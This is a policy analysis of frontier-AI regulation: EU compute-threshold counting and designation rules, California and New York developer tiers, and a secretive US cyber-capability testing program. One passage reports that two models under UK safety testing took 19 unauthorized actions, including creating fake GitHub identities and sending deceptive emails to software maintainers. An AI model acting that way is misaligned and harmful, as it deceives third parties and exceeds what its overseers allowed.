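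The formula needs care with a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many specialized blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters sit idle at any moment. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do arithmetic:

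6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the guidelines define P as the total number of parameters. But they offer the formula only for some "dense" models (models that use every parameter for every token). For models the formula doesn't cover, the developer multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

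A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, using the second method in the guidelines. This method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips are assumed to have reached half their peak speed, and 4.6 × 10^23 if they reached only 35 percent. Outsiders rarely know the true share, and even the developer has to guess it before the run begins.

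### What goes into the total

Training after the main run can push a model over a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the main run and then another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to make the model better at writing software. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model passes California's 10^26 threshold for a frontier model two-thirds of the way through the second stage. A lawyer who checked the figure only at the end of the main run would wrongly conclude that it was not a frontier model there. The model passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 an eighth of the way through the main run.

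The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines then answer several of the questions that critics of compute rules had raised:

- Compute for generating artificial training data counts, including data the developer throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count.
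- If a developer merges existing models or starts from one, the compute that went into them counts.
- Safety testing and other diagnostic work do not count.
- Failed experiments do not count if the developer discards the results and keeps only the lessons.
- The compute that trained a stronger "parent" model does not count when a developer distills it into a smaller one.

The exclusion of parent models matters most. For example, a developer could use the 405-billion-parameter model above to write a trillion tokens of training text. This takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, because generating text needs only the two forward operations per parameter per token. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including that text, would take another 1.2 × 10^24. The new model's total would be about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold, even though the model that wrote some of its training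 text took 3.8 × 10^25 to train. If the developer kept only one in ten generated tokens, it would need to generate ten times as much text, and the total would rise to 9.3 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The counting rule therefore catches some distillation, but only when the developer generates far more text than it uses.

Developers may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent, but they must document their assumptions. A company that reports 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.2 × 10^25. That tolerance is reasonable for a figure that companies must produce before training starts, but it makes the EU threshold a range in practice, and the developer's own judgment determines whether a model within that range counts as above the threshold.

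### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A developer selling into the EU has to make this estimate before its main training run. If the estimate exceeds the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the developer knows that the model will exceed the threshold. The two weeks can start before training because, according to the guidelines, developers allocate computing power months ahead and so know roughly how much they will use. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the model's total compute for as long as it develops the model.

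With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture and the tools the model will use. The Commission then judges whether the arguments succeed in "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Before rejecting them, it must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

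Developers can't win this argument by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, which the developer is managing. Biden's order also covered dangerous models even when the developer had added technical protections. This seems right for a threshold, because safeguards can fail, especially on open-weight models.

A better argument is that the model has fallen behind the frontier. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this level will rise over time. The developer of a new model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could fairly say that it is nowhere near the current frontier. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with its benchmark scores. The EU therefore uses the rebuttal procedure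 to reconcile a fixed compute threshold with a changing definition, case by case.

The obligations apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers a developer's arguments against the classification. If the Commission accepts those arguments, the obligations end on the day it tells the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

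### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy of training), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so designation is the natural way to cover a small model that works well as an agent.

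A developer whose model the Commission designates this way takes on the obligations when it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. If a model crosses the compute threshold and its developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. The obligations then apply from the date the model crossed the threshold, and the developer may be fined.

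The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protections. The list is useful to a hospital or software company that builds on a model, because it usually cannot estimate the model's compute and would otherwise have to take the developer's word.

### When another company modifies a model

Many companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the threshold is a third of 3.8 × 10^25, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission admits that few modifications now exceed the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

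If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model does too. The company that modified it must then notify the Commission and assess the risks itself, because the original developer could not have foreseen the effect of such a large change. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the company has to document only its modification and the data it used.

A company often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't find out or estimate the amount, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. For the model above, this fallback is four times stricter than the real figure, so the modifying company has a good reason to ask the original developer.

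California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, applicable only if the original model was itself covered. A fixed threshold is easier to state, but the EU's fraction scales with the size of the original model. This makes technical sense because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat identical modifications differently.

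The one-third rule measures how much compute a modification uses, but a modification that uses very little may still be dangerous. For example, removing a model's refusal to help with hacking takes a tiny fraction of its training compute. The guidelines treat a third of the original compute only as an indication of a significant change in the model's capabilities or risk, so the Commission could depart from it. But a company reading the rule would reasonably assume that a modification using far less compute brings it no new obligations.

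Different rules apply when the original developer modifies a model. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds on one main training run as a single model, whatever the versions are called, and counts the compute used for later versions toward the same total. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a model into successive "new" releases that each stay below it. Treating the versions as one model also affects deadlines. Models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this grace period can cover a new release if an earlier version from the same training run reached the market before the 2025 date.

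### How many models each line covers

When the EU guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had counted 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack. Some of these would not be covered because they perform only one task.

Higher compute thresholds cover far fewer models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, while models above 10^26 FLOP were only beginning to appear.

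*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It gives each range a 90 percent chance of containing the true number. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the one before.

From Epoch AI's figure of about 30 in mid-2025, the number of models above 10^25 would have to grow by about 40 percent a year to reach the bottom of that range and nearly double every year to reach the top. For 10^26, the Epoch AI projection that Maldonado cites implies about 55 models at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range but near the low end. Developments since their forecast are therefore consistent with it but don't favor its higher figures.

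All these counts are less certain than they look, because researchers have to infer the compute of most closed models from chips, budgets and performance. The forecasts also miss capable models that fall below the threshold. If more developers follow DeepSeek in building large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time, the number of powerful models could grow much faster than the number of models above 10^25 FLOP.

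Kumar and Manning also tried a definition that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That predictability would help an agency with a fixed number of staff. But as with any relative threshold, whether a model is covered depends on rivals' largest training runs, and the size of those runs is usually secret.

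### Changing the figure

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must change the threshold or add benchmarks whenever this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend this period by another three. This process is much faster than amending the Act.

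The Commission has so far not used its power to change the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it at set intervals. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. The two tasks belong together because, if the Commission raises the threshold, it will depend more on designation to cover dangerous models below it, and designation needs clear criteria.

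By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. State law requires the department to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The department can't change the definitions itself; it sends a report to the Legislature, which doesn't have to act on it.

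An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope as technology changed, according to a California Legislature analysis. SB 1047 would likewise have let a new state office set the compute threshold from 2027. SB 53 as enacted keeps the decision with elected legislators. This is easier to defend democratically and gives companies more warning, but it also lets unrelated state politics affect the threshold.

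New York has no comparable review, so changing its threshold takes a new statute. The state amended the RAISE Act within about three months of enacting it, but this is only limited evidence that it could change the threshold quickly, because the governor had negotiated those amendments before she signed the law and they left the 10^26 figure unchanged. South Korea's government, by contrast, can change its threshold by decree without going back to parliament.

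A rule that is easy to change can also be easy to abolish, and the American order is the clearest example. The Commerce Secretary could have revised the 10^26 figure at any time without asking Congress, but a new president could also abolish the whole scheme on his first day, as Trump did. Of the arrangements in force, the EU's looks the best designed, because the law requires the regulator to keep the number current and elected bodies can block its changes. But the regulator only has to act "when necessary", which sets no deadline. Combining California's yearly deadline with the EU regulator's power to act would fix the main weakness of each system.

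### When the figure stands still

Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, by the estimate Ansari uses. At that pace, a threshold set at the compute of the largest current run will be a tenth of the largest run's compute 20 months later. The EU threshold, for example, was close to the frontier when lawmakers were negotiating the Act in 2023, and the largest runs had passed ten times that figure by the end of 2025.

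The direct burden falls on developers of middling models, who must notify the regulator and then either comply in full or contest the classification. Rebuttals also create work for the regulator, because officials must read technical evidence and write a reasoned decision for each one. If a hundred models are above the threshold, officials will spend much of their time confirming that models are unremarkable.

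Whether a compute threshold should rise with the frontier depends on its purpose. It should rise if the purpose is to watch the few most advanced models because nobody yet knows what they can do. But if the purpose is to catch models that can do a particular kind of damage, raising the threshold exempts models that are just as capable as they were the year before. A model that can write working exploits in 2026 will still be able to write them in 2028, unless defenders have patched the software. Since training keeps getting more efficient, a threshold aimed at a fixed danger should fall.

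The EU's definition suggests the first purpose, because it refers to the most advanced models of the day, while Biden's suggested the second, because it described models that pose a serious risk to security. California's legislators chose the first, but they also found in the statute that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then require another law. Drafters who haven't chosen between the two purposes have no principled way to judge whether a threshold of 10^25 is now too low.

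### When only the developer knows the figure

Every threshold here depends on figures that the developer supplies. An outsider with a copy of an open-weight model can count its parameters but not the tokens used to train it, and a closed model's parameter count is usually secret too. The Commission concedes that determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public details about its training.

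Developers are probably more likely to make a series of defensible choices that all lower their compute estimate than to lie outright, since a false notice would expose a large company to penalties and to whistleblowing by its own employees. A developer near the threshold can assume that its chips ran at 35 percent of peak instead of 40, classify borderline work as failed experiments, and treat some of its artificial data as publicly accessible. Each choice might survive scrutiny alone, but together they could lower a model's estimate from 1.2 × 10^25 to below 10^25, and nobody outside the company would have reason to check.

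Independent measurement is some way off. Ansari reviews proposals for chips that count their own operations and finds no working prototypes. By one estimate in that review, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. Electricity use reveals that a large cluster is running, but other evidence is needed to tell AI training from a climate simulation. A simpler proposal is for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. That would miss developers who own their data centers, including some of the largest.

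For now, the best check is a regulator that can demand the records behind a developer's compute estimate. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. With a developer's chip records and token counts, officials can run both estimation methods and compare the results. If the two estimates differed by a factor of two, officials would have good reason to ask more questions.

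California's Department of Technology has no such power under the provision that sets up its review. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. At present they mostly can't, and the department would have to acknowledge this in an honest first report.

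## Designating models by what they can do

Under Executive Order 14409, officials decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by testing its hacking skills. The order contains no compute figure, so how a developer counts its training operations does not affect the decision. The government keeps the test and the passing score secret and has refused to publish the rest of the program.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

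In section 3, the White House gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set up the program. The Department of War acts through the NSA, which is mainly an intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through CISA.

Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a set of tests and a way of scoring them. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company can learn how its own model did if officials agree to tell it.

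The order is somewhat unclear about who sets the threshold and who decides which models meet it. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, which literally means that the director sets the threshold. The think tank IAPS instead reads it as letting the agencies set the threshold together while the director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the director does both. That is probably how it works in practice, since the literal wording has the director set the threshold and the order names nobody else who could designate a model.

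The director must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The director does not have to consult NIST, the federal standards agency, although NIST had a say in designing the program and the government's main civilian AI testers work there.

Each step is voluntary for the developer. Suppose a company wants to give a new model to a few dozen banks and software makers on March 31 and put it on sale in May. In February it can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If the model does, the company can let officials use it from as early as March 1, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The company and the government also choose the banks and software makers together. These "trusted partners" get the model early so they can use it to strengthen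 important systems.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the period when only the partners have the model, so the public launch could come much more than a month after the government first gets access.

The order gives the government no way to compel a developer that never asks. The NSA could presumably test the company's model after release, like any other customer, but by then defenders would have lost their early warning. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), a top NSA official wants access to "all" models, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. Section 3 also states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. However, the Center for American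 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the program voluntary "in name only" because of the export controls the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models that June.

### The August framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials reviewed it with a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies had already seen a draft and sent back changes. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the final copy, so they have been working largely from memory.

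| | Disclosed or reported | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Title, date and length; some of the contents | The wording |
| Test criteria | The order calls for tests of cyber capabilities | The tasks, the scoring and the passing score |
| Coverage | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What either phrase means; which models officials have designated |
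| Start date | Officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25 | When the final text took effect |

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the August meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the company's employees would have limited access. That is a significant demand, because AI companies use their unreleased models for everyday work. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible.

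The reported definition of a covered model doesn't match the one in the order. The order covers any model above a certain cyber score, while the framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of Axios' sources said in September that the framework's definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". It may just be a plain-language version of the order's definition, with the classified score deciding which models are covered. But if a model really has to be state of the art, it will stop being covered as soon as better models appear, however dangerous it still is.

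The White House did not disclose when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The best clue comes from a lawsuit over the program's records, in which the government had to list the documents it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the list, which includes 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The first message is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

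Officials were therefore approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. Either the classified benchmark was ready early or officials treated models as covered without it. The government also said the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them, a narrower kind of joint choice than the order's wording implies.

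### The refusal to publish

In August an unnamed White House official said that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit Protect Democracy quotes the remark in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). It had requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued four agencies on September 1, as Allen recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

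The White House science office then released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the text blacked out and learned little more than the names of two officials involved. The same month, in a letter that Semafor obtained, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. It did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It cited a draft executive order from May as the program's legal authority and withheld that draft too.

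The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, the 2015 Sharing Act, and the confidentiality of presidential communications and internal deliberations. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the national security exemption protects only classified information. Either officials have classified the framework since then, or the remark was wrong. Protect Democracy had pointed out that the order calls for only the benchmarking to be classified.

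The claim about presidential communications is also open to dispute. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the National Cyber Director's office and the agencies have no executive privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of November 6.

### What a capability threshold needs

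The NSA's tests could be good even though officials have not disclosed how they work. The conditions for a reliable capability threshold are fairly clear.

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly every task, and it can then no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. This does little harm if officials only want to know whether a model can do one fixed thing, such as write an exploit for a particular kind of flaw. A model that scores 100 percent is over the threshold, and so is its successor. Saturation matters if the threshold is supposed to rise with the frontier. The order directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the process, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets this to mean that the tests will change as models improve. If so, the testers will have to keep writing harder tasks.

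Tasks also lose their value when they leak, because a model trained on the answers will score well without having the skill. NIST is building a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which should help keep the answers out of training sets.

The testers also have to try as hard as an attacker would. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 5 percent of its attempts. A tester who runs it once will almost certainly record a failure. An attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts are independent:

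1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

So testers have to give the model many attempts and good tools. They also need a version without safeguards, because a model's refusal to hack shows only that the safeguard worked that time.

Testing models at full strength is itself risky. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviors and is now building stricter network controls. The high-security environments in the US framework should make such accidents less likely, but a model cut off from the internet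 may perform worse in tests than it would in an attacker's hands.

A test result applies only to the version tested, with the tools the testers gave it. Asking for models close to launch helps because a test of an early version would miss whatever the model learned later, but it leaves the developer little time to make changes if the result is alarming. The order has no rule for retesting a model that improves after release, whether through more training or better tools. A clear jump on the developer's own cyber tests would be a workable trigger for a retest.

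Finally, the threshold needs a margin because test scores depend partly on luck. Suppose officials want to catch every model that can solve at least 60 percent of a type of hacking task, and their benchmark has 100 independent tasks. A model whose true success rate is 60 percent will score below 60 nearly half the time. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. If officials designate every model that scores 50 or more, they will miss such a model only about 2 percent of the time.

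But they will also designate many models whose true rate is in the 50s. Using 400 tasks would halve the standard error, but realistic hacking tasks take skilled people a long time to build. A wide margin seems the less harmful mistake, since a designated model faces a review of at most 30 days, while an undetected one may reach criminals before the banks have patched anything.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

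There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. If developers could see the tasks, they might train their models on the answers, deliberately or not. A developer that knew the passing score could train a model to fall just short of it. Foreign governments might learn from the tasks which attacks American officials worry about most. The lists of trusted partners also contain commercial information that companies would not want their rivals to have.

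None of these reasons applies to the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". He seems right, because knowing whom to call, how long the review lasts or how to dispute the result doesn't help a developer cheat on the test.

The main problem for developers is that they can't plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that they may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and they had no chance to comment on the criteria. A developer selling into the EU can estimate its compute before training starts and knows which rules will apply if the total passes 10^25 floating-point operations. An American developer can ask the government, but officials can't test a model until a version of it exists, and by then the company may have promised it to customers.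 A large company that attended the August meeting can probably absorb a month's delay, but a startup that wasn't invited may not know how to ask whether its model is covered.

Secrecy can also keep the results from the people who need them. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at AI companies don't have security clearances. If the NSA finds that a model is good at a certain kind of attack, the engineers who could address it may not be allowed to hear the details. According to Ropes & Gray, foreign developers may also face objections from their own governments if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

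Outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria or keeps records that a court can review.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a sensible compromise in which officials would keep their tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. US export controls on computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed this way. The screen would miss some dangerous models, as every compute threshold does, but the NSA could still designate those. Developers whose models fall below the threshold would know that a review was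 unlikely.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

Before the order, several big developers had made testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that began as a safety institute under Biden. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

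These agreements are broader than the order in some ways. The center evaluates biological and chemical dangers as well as cybersecurity, and assessments under the order may build on its existing evaluations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The center can also test models both before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements therefore allow the center to test a model at full strength and retest it later, as a capability threshold requires. However, they do not give a model any legal status, and the center has no formal part in deciding whether to designate one.

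The center's position is now less certain. It appears to have a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Under that name it has worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark that should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's staff had begun answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If that continues, the center will be harder to present as a neutral civilian check on the NSA's judgments.

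The UK AI Security Institute also relies on cooperation. In 2025, Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that are not legally binding. The July tests show that the institute can examine leading models with important safeguards off. Its account of what went wrong was more open than anything the American government has published about its own program.

The order may complicate the British arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, and the British government did not respond to Axios' questions. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If an American developer can give a covered model only to partners that the US government has approved,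 the institute's access before release will depend on US consent, whatever the developer has agreed with the British government.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, objects mainly that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Liu would keep the benchmark classified and the program voluntary, but proposes two changes.

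The first is to bring in outside assessors. The Department of Defense (now called the Department of War) would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers, private or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Liu's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services.

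Liu grants that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable. A bigger weakness is that the laboratories, though independent of AI companies, depend on the department that includes the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The value of their check would also depend largely on what it involved. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between checking whether someone else's assessment supports its conclusions and testing with independent methods. If the laboratories only reviewed the NSA's paperwork, they could miss a flaw in its tests that a second set of tests would reveal.

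The second proposal would have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means that an organization would qualify because of what it does, such as running a power grid, rather than because it is already a customer of a particular AI company. Publishing the criteria would be easy, would expose no test material, and would let a hospital or a small bank find out whether it could apply.

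With either change, a developer still would not know whether its next model is covered, so the proposals would work best alongside a public screen. The administration does not appear to have replied to the proposals. Three weeks after Liu's article, the government told Protect Democracy that the identities of the trusted partners were exempt from disclosure too.

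## Deciding which companies and organizations are covered

A law that covers a model must also specify which company has to act, such as by filing reports or paying fines. There may be several candidates. Suppose a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, trains a model and publishes the weights. A software firm then fine-tunes a copy to summarize medical notes, and a hospital chain runs the fine-tuned model. If that model later helps someone break into the hospitals' network, a regulator could reasonably want information from any of the four organizations.

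### Developer, modifier, deployer and compute provider

The developer trains the model, chooses the data and safeguards, runs the first tests, and can change the weights, so most duties about dangerous capabilities naturally belong to it. But it sees only part of how customers use the model, and almost nothing of how people use copies they download and run on their own machines.

A modifier changes someone else's model, usually by fine-tuning. The modifier knows what it changed, and may have removed a safeguard on purpose, but it rarely has records of the original training. A deployer uses a model in a product or in its own business. The deployer is often the first to notice harm and can switch the product off, but it usually can't repair the model.

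Compute providers rent out the chips, and their records can help check a developer's compute figures, but those records don't show what the model can do. The Center for American Progress notes that Biden's 2023 order dealt with cloud companies as well as AI companies. None of the current frameworks gives compute providers special duties.

California and New York place nearly all the duties on developers. In New York, companies that only use, deploy, license or host other companies' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's definition has the same effect. This spares thousands of ordinary businesses, but it also means the hospital chain has no duty under these laws to tell anyone what it saw. It may report voluntarily, since both states accept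 incident reports from the public.

### The two tiers in California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (one trained with more than 10^26 operations) and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. The second condition excludes a firm that uses a little compute to fine-tune a very large model, because the original developer's compute does not count toward the firm's total.

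A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A frontier developer whose combined revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 therefore becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027.

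The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, copies both definitions. The duties are also mostly the same:

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Basic facts, such as contact details, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
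| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following its own safety framework |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | No retaliation; notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
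| File a disclosure statement and help pay for the regulator (New York only) | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | None in either act | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, in New York |

The penalty sections of the California and New York acts name only large frontier developers, although DWT lists New York's penalties among the provisions for all frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under either act. In California, its employees can still sue over retaliation.

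New York's disclosure statement comes closer to a licensing rule than anything in the California law. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The company must give its addresses and contacts and, if it is privately held, name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement is still a form of registration, because the act gives the state no power to refuse a properly completed statement over objections to the model.

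### The EU's provider

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider". This is broadly whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free. The Act has no revenue test for providers, so a five-person company can be one.

Every provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and supply information to companies that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

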